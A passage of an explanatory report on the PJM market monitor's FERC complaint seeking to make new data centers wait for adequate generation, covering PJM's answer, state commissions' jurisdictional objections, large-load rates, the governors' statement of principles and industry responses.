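The Joint Consumer Advocates also cited a 2006 precedent, in which FERC ruled that PJM's capacity market was unjust and unreasonable because it did not maintain enough capacity to keep the system reliable. The ruling shows that a shortage can make PJM's rules unlawful, which is close to what the monitor wanted FERC to find. But the replacement FERC accepted was a new way of buying capacity, from which today's auction developed, and not a limit on demand.

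The advocates overstate their case when they write in their brief that PJM first considered cutting power to homes, hospitals and schools to make room for data centers. PJM's August 2025 proposal was to curtail new large loads, and it exempted hospitals. Their objection to PJM's later plan to review who loses power first in an emergency is stronger, since that review could affect anyone.

### PJM's answer

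PJM filed its answer on the same day as the advocates' brief. It made four objections, nearly all of them about procedure.

PJM's main objection was that the monitor had not identified a violation. FERC's rules require a complainant to name the action or inaction that breaks a law or regulation and to explain how it does so. FERC has dismissed complaints that failed to cite a specific provision. The monitor did cite provisions, but it used them to show that PJM had the authority to make data centers wait, not that PJM had broken a rule. Under the heading where a complainant must identify the violation, it wrote only that PJM was not exercising its authority. That would be a violation only if PJM had a duty to exercise it. The monitor believed PJM had that duty, but the texts it cited support the duty less well than they support the authority.

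PJM also called the complaint premature because its board was still considering twelve proposals and had not yet made the decision the monitor was challenging. PJM added that the monitor could comment if PJM later proposed a tariff change. This objection was fair for the parts of the complaint about curtailment plans, but less so for the rest. PJM was already adding data centers under its existing rules and could continue without proposing anything, which would leave the monitor no new filing to oppose. PJM also wrote that it might carry out the board's decision by revising its manuals instead of its tariff. The objection became much weaker a month later, when the board decided not to create a queue.

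According to PJM, the monitor had really filed a petition for a declaratory order, which is a request that FERC settle what the law is. Such petitions have their own filing requirements, which the monitor had not met. PJM could point to the complaint's wording, which refers to "uncertainty" about the market rules and the need to "remove confusion". PJM's description fits the monitor's request for a finding that PJM has authority, but it fits less well with the request that FERC order PJM to change its tariff, because such an order is an ordinary remedy in a section 206 case.

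Finally, PJM argued that a ruling would pre-empt the national rule on large customers that FERC was considering at the Energy Secretary's direction. It cited a 1984 appeals court decision, *City of Anaheim v. FERC*, for the principle that an agency should not use a single case to replace a pending rulemaking. The monitor had acknowledged that the subjects might overlap. But PJM also stressed that the Energy Secretary's proposal did not discourage utilities from filing their own tariff changes in the meantime. On this view, the monitor had to wait for the national rule but PJM did not. In June 2026, FERC issued separate orders to six grid operators instead of a single national rule, partly because it expected this to be faster.

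In its answer, PJM did not say specifically whether it has the authority to make a data center wait. It formally disputed the monitor's claim only through a standard sentence denying every allegation it did not expressly admit. It gave no reason for thinking the claim false, and it did not discuss the Reliability Assurance Agreement or the passage from Order No. 2000. PJM probably had little to gain from taking a position. If it had claimed the authority, the monitor would have asked why it was not using it, and if it had said it lacked the authority, it would have ruled out an option that its board was still considering.

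The silence gives some support to the monitor's complaint that nobody would defend the assumption behind the stakeholder talks, but it does not show that the assumption was wrong, because the monitor had the burden of proof.

### Homes and factories

The monitor wanted a queue only for large new data centers, but its reasoning applies to any new demand. For example, 100,000 new homes in PJM's territory that each draw 3 kW at the peak would add 300 MW of demand, as much as a big data center. If PJM is short of capacity, it knows that it cannot serve those homes reliably by the monitor's definition, but nobody proposes to leave them without power until a new plant opens.

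The practical reason for treating data centers differently is that they account for nearly all the growth. The Joint Consumer Advocates cite testimony from Commonwealth Edison, the Chicago area's utility, that requests from large customers rose from 80 MW in 2019 to 8,272 MW in 2025. One decision about a large site can matter as much as thousands of decisions about houses and is easier to make.

These are good reasons for a rule about large customers, and FERC has accepted such rules elsewhere. In January 2026 it let the Southwest Power Pool, another regional grid operator, apply special studies and operating requirements to new sites above 50 MW on high-voltage lines, or above 10 MW at 69 kilovolts or below. FERC found the extra requirements reasonable because of how such large sites operate. But the Southwest Power Pool had written the threshold into its tariff, whereas the monitor needs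 to find one in agreements that, as far as the complaint shows, do not distinguish data centers from other sources of demand, such as housing estates.

Exempting factories from the wait would be harder to justify. The Southwest Power Pool's rule covers any commercial or industrial site of the right size, as does the definition of a large load that FERC suggested for PJM in June. A 100 MW steel mill uses as much capacity as a 100 MW data center. If PJM made only the data center wait, it would have to explain why this was not undue discrimination, which the Federal Power Act prohibits. The monitor could cite how fast and uncertain data center growth is, but the simplest solution would be to make the steel mill wait too.

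### A data center that accepts interruption

The monitor's definition of reliable service also doesn't account well for customers who would accept less reliable service. The operator of a data center with good backup generators might rather connect next year and lose grid power for a few days than wait until 2030. That option is hard to reconcile with the monitor's position that "all loads should be treated as full transmission customers".

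FERC seems to disagree. On 18 December 2025, three weeks after the complaint, it ordered PJM to create new transmission services for data centers built alongside power plants. Two of them do not guarantee delivery, and one is temporary, for customers waiting for grid upgrades.

The Southwest Power Pool is an even closer example, because its service also applies when generation is short. In June 2026 FERC accepted its plan to serve large sites when power is available, until they have secured enough generation and transmission for ordinary service. A customer can use this service for at most seven years, which gives it a reason to find permanent supply. So it can be just and reasonable to serve a customer for years without holding full reserves for that customer, provided the customer agrees.

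The monitor could reply that the data center's consent is not enough, because PJM may be unable to enforce the interruption and other customers have not agreed to share that risk. But this objection applies only if PJM can't enforce the interruption. The Southwest Power Pool requires large sites to have equipment that lets a grid operator disconnect them remotely. If PJM required similar equipment and had a clear legal right to use it, it could protect its other customers without making every data center wait.

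### A data center that already has a contract

The complaint does not define a "new" data center. The term clearly excludes data centers that are already running and includes those still in early planning, but it is unclear whether it covers projects with a signed contract for electric service and perhaps a half-finished building.

On a strict reading of the monitor's argument, PJM should make the project wait even though the utility signed the contract, because PJM still knows that it lacks the capacity. The developer would then have relied on a promise that, according to the monitor, could never have been honored on time under PJM's rules.

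The usual way to avoid this is to apply a new rule only to later projects. When FERC told PJM in June to fix its procedures for large loads, it said it did not intend to disrupt existing commercial arrangements. It asked for a reasonable period of adjustment and extra time for agreements close to completion. A new rule can easily include a starting date, but this approach is awkward for the monitor because it maintained that PJM's rules had always included the power to make data centers wait.

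Contracts also weaken the advocates' claim that a queue would save existing capacity for existing customers. PJM's forecasts include many data centers with contracts, so PJM has bought some of its capacity for them. Making such a project wait would give its share of that capacity to others, and the developer could fairly ask for a justification.

### From a duty to plan to a power to refuse

The monitor writes that it is "implicit, if not explicit" that PJM cannot knowingly compromise reliability. This has some merit, because PJM has to plan for adequate capacity but cannot order anyone to build a power plant. If it cannot limit demand either, it has to meet its target with forecasts, auctions and persuasion, which may not be enough when data centers come online faster than power plants.

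But many planners have duties of this kind. They work out what the region will need, warn of shortages and try to buy more supply. PJM's rules give it ways to do this, such as a backstop procurement if the auction fails repeatedly. A planner that has done all this and is still short of supply has not necessarily broken a rule. FERC took a similar view of the NERC standards in its March ruling, RTO Insider reported, finding that they require PJM to identify a shortage but not to fix it.

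The implied power would also be large. A queue could delay a project worth billions of dollars for years, and PJM would have to decide who went first and what counted as enough supply. Terms with that much effect on service normally belong in the tariff, where customers can read and challenge them. FERC objected in its June order that PJM's tariff was too vague even about how PJM and the utilities study large loads, so it would be strange to read the same tariff as giving PJM an unwritten power to refuse them.

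The monitor's fallback position, that PJM needs explicit rules whether or not it already has the power to make data centers wait, is therefore more convincing than its main one. PJM could have avoided the question of whether it has that power by proposing a queue itself under section 205, which the monitor could not do. FERC would still have had to decide how far a queue could go without intruding on the states' authority over retail customers.

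## How the states responded, and who decides on connections

Most of the state officials who responded to the complaint agreed with the market monitor that data centers were straining PJM's supply, but they disagreed about whether PJM should be the one to make them wait. Nine utility commissions told FERC that a PJM queue would take over decisions that belong to the states. Consumer advocates from five states supported the monitor, some of them disagreeing with their own state's commission. The weak point in the commissions' case is that a data center approved by one state can raise costs in another, whose officials had no say in the approval.

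### How a data center gets connected

The utility that receives a developer's application conducts its own studies and applies its own requirements. Only some utilities have written special procedures for large sites, according to FERC's June 2026 order. The utility works out whether its lines can carry the extra power and plans any upgrades. It presents the upgrades to a PJM committee, where others can comment, and PJM adds them to its regional plan if they pass a "do no harm" test for the wider grid.

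Customers in the utility's own zone, roughly its service territory, pay for these local upgrades. When several data centers and other causes together create a need for a regional line, PJM divides the cost more widely. For the main regional reliability projects, it charges half the cost to all zones according to their peak demand and the other half to the zones whose power flows use the line. Buckeye, which supplies rural electric cooperatives in Ohio, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth in Dominion's zone, largely from data centers, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM.

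A county can stop or delay a project by refusing to rezone the land, and a utility can do so by saying that its lines are full. In March 2023, AEP Ohio stopped signing agreements with new data centers in central Ohio because it lacked the transmission to serve them. So data centers in PJM have had to wait before, without a ruling from FERC. But these limits depend on zoning and transmission, not on whether the region has enough power plants.

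### Where federal authority ends

Section 201(b) of the Federal Power Act divides authority between FERC and the states, and it also leaves regulation of power plants to the states. A large data center involves both federal and state authority. Its power normally arrives over the interstate grid, but the utility's sale to it is a retail sale, and state and local officials decide whether the developer can build on the site.

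In its June order, FERC claimed exclusive authority over how PJM and the utilities study requests for transmission service for large loads, including whether they can provide the service and which upgrades it would need. FERC left the states in charge of the terms of retail sales, which companies may sell to retail customers, and the siting and construction of the data center. It wrote it did not need to settle its authority over other aspects of adding large loads "at this time". Whether PJM can refuse a data center because generation is short appears to be one of those aspects.

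When the monitor filed its complaint, FERC had not settled even this much about who decides on connections, and PJM said in its answer that the "jurisdictional boundaries" were unresolved.

The Joint Consumer Advocates argued that a queue would stay within federal authority because PJM would be giving a "qualified no" to the utility that uses the interstate grid, not to the data center. They also cited *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association*, in which the Supreme Court held that federal rules do not intrude on state authority merely by affecting retail sales, even substantially.

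This is a reasonable argument, but affecting a retail sale is not quite the same as preventing one. The 2016 case was about what wholesale markets pay customers who volunteer to cut their electricity use, and FERC's rule let any state bar its customers from taking part. Under the monitor's queue, neither the data center nor its state would have had a choice.

### The regulators' joint answer

The utility commissions in PJM's territory act together through the Organization of PJM States, Inc. (OPSI). They set out their position in OPSI's *Motion for Acceptance of Late-Filed Answer and Answer*, dated 18 December 2025. OPSI filed it three days late because its members needed time to coordinate.

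Nine commissions supported the answer: those of Delaware, Indiana, Kentucky, Maryland, Michigan, New Jersey, North Carolina, Tennessee and Washington, DC. Five abstained: those of Illinois, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Virginia and West Virginia. None voted against it.

The abstentions weaken the answer somewhat, because the abstaining states include ones where utilities expect some of the fastest growth. Virginia has the region's best-known cluster of data centers. AES Ohio, a utility around Dayton, forecasts more than 6.3 GW of new demand by 2032, which would nearly triple its current peak. OPSI did not explain the abstentions.

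OPSI agreed that the monitor "rightly notes" the effect of data centers on prices and on the region's supply, and it welcomed the attempt to protect existing customers. But it called the remedy "legally impermissible and practically suboptimal", for several reasons:

- Under section 201(b), decisions about facilities and sales that serve end customers belong to the states.
- Utilities have an obligation to serve under state law, and a PJM queue could disrupt it.
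- Many states have already approved special terms for large industrial customers, which a PJM queue could contradict.
- A single queue would cover 14 jurisdictions with different policies, so it would probably cause conflict among the states as well as between the states and FERC.

The legal argument is less clear than OPSI suggested. The monitor did not ask PJM to regulate power plants or local distribution lines, and a site that draws several hundred megawatts usually needs a high-voltage connection. OPSI also warned against giving PJM "carte blanche" to override state decisions, but the monitor wanted PJM to delay a data center only when there was too little capacity or transmission.

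A better objection rests on the obligation to serve, which generally requires a utility to serve customers in its territory who meet its terms. If PJM told a utility to make a data center wait and the state told it to connect the data center, the utility could not obey both. FERC would have to decide which instruction prevailed. The monitor did not discuss this problem in the complaint.

OPSI was also right about conflict among the states. Suppose PJM has room for one more 500 MW data center and two are ready, one in a state that has offered tax breaks to attract the industry and one in a state that has not. PJM would have to choose between them, and the complaint does not specify how. Even a first-come, first-served rule would favor the states where developers applied earliest.

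OPSI also worried that the definition of a "large" load might be too broad. It cited the monitor's comments on the national rule and suggested that the threshold could be as low as 5 MW, which would cover many ordinary factories. A higher threshold, such as the 50 MW that PJM's board later chose, would answer much of this objection.

### What OPSI wanted instead

OPSI preferred to give the suppliers of new large loads an incentive to bring a matching amount of new generation, storage or demand response. The demand response could come from the data center or from other customers who agreed to it. In a shortage, utilities would have to curtail the new large loads, in line with each state's laws, before curtailing anyone else and before PJM called on demand response. OPSI also wanted faster connections for power plants and more long-term contracts between buyers and producers.

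The alternative had wider support than the answer itself. Staff at 12 commissions, including those of Virginia, Ohio, Pennsylvania and West Virginia, backed a staff position statement that OPSI (2025) published in November. Illinois and New Jersey abstained. The states that abstained in December therefore probably did so more to avoid taking a side on the complaint than because they opposed the alternative.

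The plan resembles connect and manage, which PJM's board adopted four weeks after OPSI's answer. Both depend on each state letting its utilities cut off data centers first. A state that never allows this also affects its neighbors, because PJM will be less certain of getting the reduction it needs.

### Disagreement within the states

Pennsylvania officials took three different positions on the complaint. The state's consumer advocate signed the brief supporting the monitor, its utility commission abstained from OPSI's answer, and Governor Josh Shapiro wanted FERC to consider the case but not grant the monitor's request.

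Shapiro first defended the monitor's right to a hearing. Trade groups for power producers and data centers had asked FERC to dismiss the complaint before other parties filed their comments. According to PhillyVoice's *Shapiro opposes tech giants' push to dismiss case* (2025), the governor's lawyers filed a motion on 10 December arguing that FERC should wait for a full record. By then nearly 40 companies, agencies and individuals had asked to take part.

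RTO Insider reported that Shapiro, in his own comments, agreed that PJM had no way to moderate demand growth but opposed "rationing" connections. He wanted PJM to bring new capacity online faster and encourage large customers to accept curtailment. "Rationing" is a fair word for the queue, but it also describes curtailment, which limits who gets power during a shortage. Shapiro's plan depends on new capacity arriving quickly, but new gas plants now take nearly four years.

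Maryland's utility commission supported OPSI's answer, while the state's Office of People's Counsel supported the complaint. People's Counsel David Lapp argued that connecting data centers "with city-sized power demands" without enough generation raises other customers' costs and exposes them to reliability risks. Delaware's commission and public advocate also took opposite sides.

Two environmental groups, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Sierra Club, shared the monitor's concerns but opposed the complaint. RTO Insider reports that they found the request too vague and thought it would intrude on state authority. They also thought it could hinder PJM's efforts to keep other customers from paying costs caused by data centers, presumably because a ruling that data centers must wait might prevent PJM from protecting them in other ways. They preferred that FERC address the problem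 in cases it already had open, including one about market power in the capacity auction and another about the cost of local transmission projects.

The Natural Resources Defense Council's charge of vagueness was justified, but the group also had a competing plan, one of the two behind "connect and manage."

New Jersey's Board of Public Utilities, the state's utility commission, told FERC that state oversight of large loads would not be enough on its own, because their effects on cost and reliability cross state lines. Yet it also voted for OPSI's answer, which defended the states' authority.

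A November letter to PJM from the staff of the New Jersey Board of Public Utilities (2025) helps explain this. The staff wanted a mandatory regional rule on who pays, and acknowledged that the monitor's plan "fully insulates existing customers". But they preferred the Natural Resources Defense Council's version, in which PJM would stop buying capacity for large loads that did not bring their own. Each state would then decide whether to refuse the connection, curtail the data center first or find another solution.

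The consumer advocates claim there is a regulatory gap. According to Advanced Energy United's *PJM Board and PJM States, Alongside the White House*, FERC found in its order of 18 December that federal and state authority over data centers built beside power plants overlapped, with no gap between them. But the advocates' practical problem remains, because both regulators can have some authority over a data center without either requiring anyone to check the region's supply.

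### A data center in Virginia and a bill in New Jersey

If Virginia approves a large data center and New Jersey's customers pay more as a result, New Jersey's commission cannot refuse the connection or change Virginia's rates. It also cannot excuse New Jersey's utilities from paying their share of PJM's costs.

In the small region from earlier sections, a 100 MW data center raised the capacity price from $100 to $150 per MW-day. If that region were divided into two equal states, each would need 468 MW of capacity. If the first state approved the data center, customers in the second would pay $70,200 a day for capacity instead of $46,800, a 50% increase, although their own demand had not changed. Existing customers in the first state would face the same increase, but their state would also get construction jobs and tax revenue, and its officials would have had a chance to reject the project.

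Transmission can have a similar effect. If the data center contributes to the need for a $1 billion regional line, PJM spreads $500 million of the cost across all zones. Customers in a zone with 10% of the region's peak demand pay $50 million of that, however little they use the line.

Because the last three auctions reached the price cap, one more data center in Virginia cannot currently raise New Jersey's capacity price, but it can add to the shortage, and the whole region shares that risk. The price increase came from many earlier decisions, most of which probably looked harmless to the state that made them.

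The monitor's queue would protect New Jersey by making the Virginia project wait, but it would override Virginia's right to decide on the connection. OPSI's alternative would let Virginia connect the data center and cut it off first in a shortage. That would help with reliability but do less to limit the price. In its answer, OPSI did not say whether PJM would still buy capacity for a data center whose supplier had brought no capacity, and New Jersey's bill depends heavily on this.

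Christine Guhl-Sadovy, president of New Jersey's commission, wrote to PJM on 27 March 2026, four days after FERC denied the complaint. PJM's members had just agreed on the scope of their work on connect and manage, and had excluded any change to the demand in the capacity auction. She objected that existing customers would keep paying for generation that data centers had made necessary (New Jersey Board of Public Utilities, 2026). She noted that under PJM's method, suppliers can owe these costs even if they serve no data centers, or if the expected data centers never appear. She also rejected the idea that states could solve this themselves, because they "cannot guarantee that they have all the tools" to charge the costs to the new large loads.

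PJM's chief executive, Mills (2026), replied on 1 June that the board had adopted connect and manage to protect consumers too, by reducing the risk of forced power cuts. This did not answer her point about cost. The board moved toward her position in its July plan, but FERC rejected most of that plan, partly because some of it appeared to fall outside federal jurisdiction, as Troutman Energy Report noted.

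The Virginia example is a strong argument for a regional rule, but not necessarily for a queue. PJM could let Virginia decide whether to connect the data center, then charge the extra capacity cost to the data center's electricity supplier. New Jersey would then have much less reason to object. But PJM bills suppliers, not data centers, so Virginia would still have to make sure that the supplier did not pass the cost on to households.

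### State rates and laws for large loads

States have mostly used electricity rates, not queues, to control the risks from data centers. The usual method is a long contract with a minimum payment, so a developer who asks for 500 MW and uses 100 MW still pays for much of what the utility built.

Regulators in three PJM states approved such rates in 2025:

| Utility | Customers covered | Minimum payment | Contract length |
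|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion Energy, Virginia | 25 MW or more | 85% of contracted demand for transmission and distribution, 60% for generation | 14 years |
| AEP Ohio | New data centers above 25 MW | 85% of contracted demand | Up to 12 years |
| Indiana Michigan Power, Indiana | 70 MW at one site, or 150 MW across several | 80% of contracted demand | At least 12 years |

Indiana's commission acted in February and Ohio's in July. On 25 November 2025, the day the monitor filed its complaint, Virginia's State Corporation Commission approved Dominion's rate, which is to take effect in January 2027. Under that rate, a data center that contracts for 100 MW but uses only 30 MW would pay for 85 MW of wires and 60 MW of generation.

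Other states have taken similar steps. Maryland's Next Generation Energy Act, passed in 2025, requires utilities to write special rates for very large customers, generally those of 100 MW or more. Delmarva Power, which serves Delaware and part of Maryland, proposed a new class in December 2025 for customers of at least 25 MW, with an application process for those of at least 50 MW. In Pennsylvania, Shapiro introduced development standards called GRID in his 2026–27 budget proposal. The state says they cover energy, water, the environment, local jobs and openness with nearby communities.

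These rates can serve some of the same purpose as a queue, because they discourage developers who are not serious. After Ohio approved its rate, AEP Ohio's list of data center requests fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. No developer had to wait for a power plant, but many apparently did not want to pay for electricity they might never use. Fewer speculative requests also make PJM's forecast more accurate, which helps customers in every state.

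But the minimum payments go to the utility that serves the data center, so they mainly protect that utility's other customers. Dominion's rate doesn't directly help a household in New Jersey whose capacity price has gone up. Groups representing public power utilities and cooperatives similarly warned in comments to FERC that state rates for large loads may not protect wholesale transmission customers, who could be left paying for upgrades if the expected demand never arrives.

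New Jersey's staff pointed to a Texas law, Senate Bill 6, as a precedent for requiring large loads to be flexible. Unlike PJM's states, Texas can set rules for both the wholesale market and retail customers, because FERC does not regulate wholesale sales within the state's main grid. In PJM, a similar policy would need FERC and more than a dozen commissions to act consistently.

### The statement of principles

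On 16 January 2026, while the complaint was still before FERC, the Trump administration and the governors of all 13 PJM states issued a joint Statement of Principles. Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed it near the White House with Glenn Youngkin of Virginia, Wes Moore of Maryland and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, CBS News reported. (Some accounts, including the National Governors Association's *Governors Collaborate to Ensure Regional Energy Affordability*, date the signing to 15 January.)

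According to FERC, the statement called on PJM to:

1. Hold a backstop auction by September 2026 that would guarantee new power plants a price for 15 years.
2. Charge the cost to suppliers whose new data centers had neither secured their own new capacity nor agreed to curtailment.
3. Extend the limits on capacity prices to the next two auctions.
4. Improve its forecasts of large loads.
5. Speed up its studies of new power plants.
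6. Reform the capacity market.

The Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Calls for Emergency Power Auction to Build Big Power Plants* (2026) put the goal at more than $15 billion of new generation. Pennsylvania added that PJM's process for connecting power plants should have a firm 150-day deadline.

The governors and the monitor both thought that data centers should pay for the supply they need, and the governors wanted them to pay whether or not they used the power. But under the statement, a data center could bring new capacity, accept curtailment or pay for capacity that PJM bought, and none of these options involved waiting to connect. This was a setback for the monitor, because the governors of every state in PJM had endorsed a remedy that did not include the monitor's proposed queue.

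Neither the statement nor PJM's own backstop plan resolved what should happen before the new plants opened. A data center that chose to pay would have a fair claim to full service in the meantime, even though the region would still be short of generation.

The plan also relied on the states. PJM would charge the suppliers, and the governors promised to work with their utility commissions on passing the costs to data centers. Guhl-Sadovy's warning about the states' limited tools came ten weeks later. Youngkin left office the day after the announcement, and New Jersey also changed governors within days, so new administrations had to carry out part of the agreement.

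PJM did not help draft the statement and was not obliged to follow it, and any auction would need FERC's approval. Advanced Energy United reports that PJM was not at the announcement. It also reports that Jacob Finkel, representing Shapiro, criticized PJM's board chair at a members' meeting on 22 January for not taking the proposal more seriously. Finkel was particularly unhappy that the board had not adopted the extension of the price cap. PJM later proposed the extension, and FERC accepted it on 28 April.

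### Threats to leave PJM

The governors were acting partly out of frustration that their states have no formal power over PJM's decisions. Pennsylvania complained in 2025 that the states have no representation among PJM's roughly 1,000 members. The states can only advise PJM informally or file comments after it has acted.

Shapiro had already warned in late February 2025 that Pennsylvania could pursue an independent energy strategy if PJM did not adapt, and that the state was "exploring all options", according to Energy Central. The same article quotes FERC's concern that one or more major utilities might discuss joining another grid operator or operating alone.

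Leaving PJM would be difficult for Pennsylvania. Its utilities, not its governor, are PJM's members, and they would need FERC's approval to withdraw their transmission lines. The lines would still connect the state to its neighbors, and someone would have to take over running the grid and buying capacity. But the threat has some weight because Pennsylvania generates more electricity than it uses. If its plants no longer counted toward PJM's supply, the states that depend on imports would have a larger shortage.

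So far, the governors have mainly tried to gain more influence within PJM. Shapiro hosted all 13 of them in Philadelphia in September 2025, and the meeting led to a permanent group, the PJM Governors Collaborative. FERC took up the question at a conference in July 2026, where giving the states more influence appeared to have broad support (Howland, 2026, *FERC will impose reforms if PJM fails to adopt changes by September*).

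PJM's members approved a reform plan in September. *A “Grave Legitimacy Crisis” at PJM* (Altenburg, 2026) quotes PJM's report to FERC, which acknowledged that the states' representatives, OPSI and the governors' group, found the plan unsatisfactory. By 9 October, governors from both parties had signed an agreement to work together on PJM (Reed, 2026, *Governors sign electric capacity agreement to collaborate in PJM territory*). New Jersey's new governor, Mikie Sherrill, joined them in seeking a larger role for the states in decisions about bills and reliability (Knapp, 2026, *Governors unite to demand accountability from power grid operator PJM*).

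At the start of December 2026, the consumer advocates of Maryland and four other states were still asking FERC to postpone the capacity auction due on 9 December. PJM replied that the auction should go ahead, citing the existing price limits and the disruption a delay would cause, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026).

The states will also have to deal with curtailment. *What the midterms mean for data center developers in PJM* (Allsup, 2026) reports that the leaders who won office in November campaigned on energy costs and limits on data centers, and that they will now help write the curtailment rules.

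## How utilities, power producers and data center developers responded

Trade groups for data centers and power producers asked FERC to dismiss the complaint, and several large power companies protested it. Their interests differed. Developers wanted to connect quickly, owners of existing plants were earning high capacity prices, and utilities had a duty to serve new customers. Some of the same companies opposed each other in a related dispute over data centers built beside power plants. Utilities and the market monitor were often on the same side in that dispute.

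### The filings at FERC

The Data Center Coalition and the PJM Power Providers Group (P3) jointly asked FERC to dismiss the complaint. The coalition's members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, and P3 represents power plant owners. The two groups filed on 5 December 2025, according to Global Transmission's *PJM, others challenge large load interconnection filings at FERC*. That was ten days after the complaint and ten days before the comment deadline.

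They sought dismissal on procedural grounds, PhillyVoice reported. They called the complaint flawed on several levels and wrote that briefing it would be "a distraction and a waste of time", according to Utility Dive. They also argued that the complaint would slow the large-load cases already open at FERC and PJM, and that the resulting uncertainty would hinder data center development.

The worry about delay was reasonable, since PJM's board was about to choose a policy. The point about uncertainty is weaker, because whether PJM could make a data center wait was already unsettled, and a procedural dismissal would not settle it. Developers who wanted an answer before spending billions of dollars would have learned more from a ruling.

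Four others filed protests: Constellation and Talen, which both own nuclear plants; FirstEnergy, which owns utilities in several PJM states; and the Electric Power Supply Association, a national trade group for power producers. According to RTO Insider, they argued that the monitor had not shown PJM to be failing any reliability standard. This argument addresses the substance more than the request for dismissal did, but like PJM's own answer, it is still mainly about the burden of proof, so a company could make it without claiming that the region had enough power plants.

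The timing also happened to favor the protesters. Comments were due on 15 December, when the shortage cited in the complaint was about 200 MW. Two days later, PJM announced that it was more than 6,600 MW short.

LS Power, another power producer, disputed that there was a shortage in August 2025, when PJM asked for comments on its idea of non-capacity-backed load. The company's modeling showed PJM's reserve margin staying above 10% for the next several auctions, a level it called fairly common elsewhere, Utility Dive reported. That forecast has held so far, as the next two auctions each secured a margin of nearly 15%. But PJM's target is 20%, so LS Power was in effect arguing for a lower standard.

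Amazon, Google and Microsoft seem to have sought dismissal of the case through the Data Center Coalition. Some headlines reported that the companies had sought it themselves, but RTO Insider names no technology company among the protesters. The three had also taken their own positions in PJM's stakeholder talks, where the industry's reasons are easier to see than in the dispute over dismissal.

### The charge of discrimination

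In talks over PJM's plan to curtail new data centers first, developers mainly objected that PJM had no right to single them out. That objection also applies to the market monitor's request that new data centers wait for enough generation. Constellation, which hopes to sell the developers power, agreed that PJM's plan placed "unjustified burdens" on new customers.

One of the most detailed objections came from a company or agency that PJM's *Stakeholder Comments* (2025) identifies only as "Organization 1". The organization has a legal duty to serve customers, so it is probably a utility. It argued that PJM could not fairly place obligations on one class of customers "based solely on their size and when they showed up", and it expected FERC to reject mandatory curtailment as discriminatory.

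The monitor had replied to this charge before it filed the complaint. In its October memo, Monitoring Analytics pointed out that the Federal Power Act prohibits only *undue* discrimination, so FERC can allow different treatment where there is a relevant difference. It argued that large data centers are a class whose impact on everyone else justifies special requirements. It said PJM would unduly discriminate against other customers if it let data centers add "massive amounts of load" that it could not serve reliably, because those customers would bear the risk and the higher prices.

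Ohio's utility commission had already accepted part of this reasoning when it limited AEP Ohio's new rate to data centers. In a November letter to PJM, its federal energy advocate explained that the commission had found that data centers pose risks that manufacturers do not. But the commission was applying state law, and it was worried about power lines going unused, not about a shortage of generation.

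The monitor's reply addresses size but not "when they showed up". If two neighboring, identical 300 MW data centers were connected in 2024 and ready in 2027, respectively, they would add the same amount to peak demand, but only the second would have to wait. The best defense is that any queue works this way. PJM makes new power plants wait behind earlier applicants, and few people consider that discriminatory in itself.

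The discrimination argument is therefore fairly weak against a queue that covers every customer above a certain size. It is stronger against a rule that indefinitely makes data centers the first customers to have their power cut, which is closer to what the companies opposed in August.

### What the technology companies offered instead

Amazon's data center business asked PJM in August to drop the curtailment plan. It suggested that data centers could volunteer to bring their own energy resources in return for a faster connection. That autumn Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined three power producers, Calpine, Constellation and Talen, in a counterproposal that Meta did not sign.

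Under this plan, data centers could volunteer to cut their electricity use for 24 to 100 hours a year, according to Latitude Media's *Hyperscalers give PJM a counterproposal on load flexibility*. That is 0.3% to 1.1% of the time. PJM would also get a new emergency step in which data centers switched to their backup generators. Aniruddh Mohan of the consultancy Brattle told Latitude Media that this many hours might be enough "under many conditions" if enough data centers volunteered. The plan included no fallback for PJM if too few did.

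The monitor doubted that they would. Many data centers are meant to run 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. But a data center with enough backup generators can keep running through a much longer loss of grid power, and many have them. Protect Fauquier (2025), a residents' group in northern Virginia, estimated from state permits that Virginia had approved 22 GW of backup generators at data centers, including 12 GW in Loudoun County. The group cited these figures as a warning, because most of the generators burn diesel and some are a few hundred feet from homes and schools.

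The final version, the *Joint Stakeholder Package* (2025) of 19 November, also included a special auction for new power plants. According to a letter from Talen that PJM published, the auction would take place if the regular one bought less than 98% of PJM's requirement two years in a row, and the winners could get contracts of up to 15 years. PJM has since bought about 96% of its requirement in two consecutive auctions, so the companies' test would have triggered the special auction in July 2026, while PJM's existing rules required a third shortfall.

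The Data Center Coalition, the developers' trade group, sponsored a second voluntary plan with state governors, Exelon and PPL. This plan came closer to what the monitor wanted because it linked some data centers' connections to supply. Under the *Joint Proposal For CIFP LLA*, a data center could get a faster connection by financing accredited capacity equal to its own demand plus the reserve margin. If the new capacity was late, the data center could connect only if it agreed to be cut off just before PJM started forced outages.

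There were two large differences from the monitor's plan. A data center could connect in the ordinary way without bringing capacity, and any capacity it did bring did not have to be new. A developer could pay to keep open a plant that would otherwise close, or support one that had failed to sell its capacity in the last auction. Keeping an old plant open helps in a shortage, but few plants now fail to sell their capacity, so developers can find little to spare.

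According to Pennsylvania's consumer advocate (PA OCA, 2025), the plan's sponsors argued that requiring new load to be backed with capacity was unnecessary and beyond PJM's authority. East Kentucky Power Cooperative, a utility that owns its own plants, saw the lack of such a requirement as the plan's main defect. It told PJM that the plan had "no mechanism to defer" data centers that brought no capacity.

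### The threat to build elsewhere

Developers and their allies also warned that strict rules would drive data centers out of the region. Advanced Energy United, a clean energy trade group, expected them to look for places where they could get capacity. Organization 1 thought PJM was sending data centers "a clear message" that it did not want them.

The threat to build elsewhere is credible, since developers can choose among many regions, but how much it matters depends on how many projects PJM can do without. Dominion alone has received requests for more than 40 GW of data centers in Virginia, about twice its current capacity in the state, according to Newser. That is more than the 34 GW of large loads that PJM accepted for its entire territory in its forecast for 2030. Many of the requests are probably duplicates or will never go ahead, and utilities have since lowered their forecasts. Even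 so, Dominion could lose a large share of the real projects and still have customers.

A county that loses a data center loses construction jobs and tax revenue, and the utility loses a customer. Households elsewhere in PJM may be better off because the capacity shortage gets smaller. The argument that investment will leave is therefore a good one to make to a governor but a weaker one to make to FERC, which has to consider what all customers pay.

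### What each group had at stake

**Utilities** earn a regulated profit on the lines and substations they build, so a new data center usually means more profitable investment. *OPC asks federal regulators to expand and clarify 'show cause' order*, from Maryland's consumer advocate, the Office of People's Counsel, describes a hypothetical 200 MW data center whose transmission would require $36 million of revenue in the first year, including $15 million from customers other than data centers. A queue would postpone this income.

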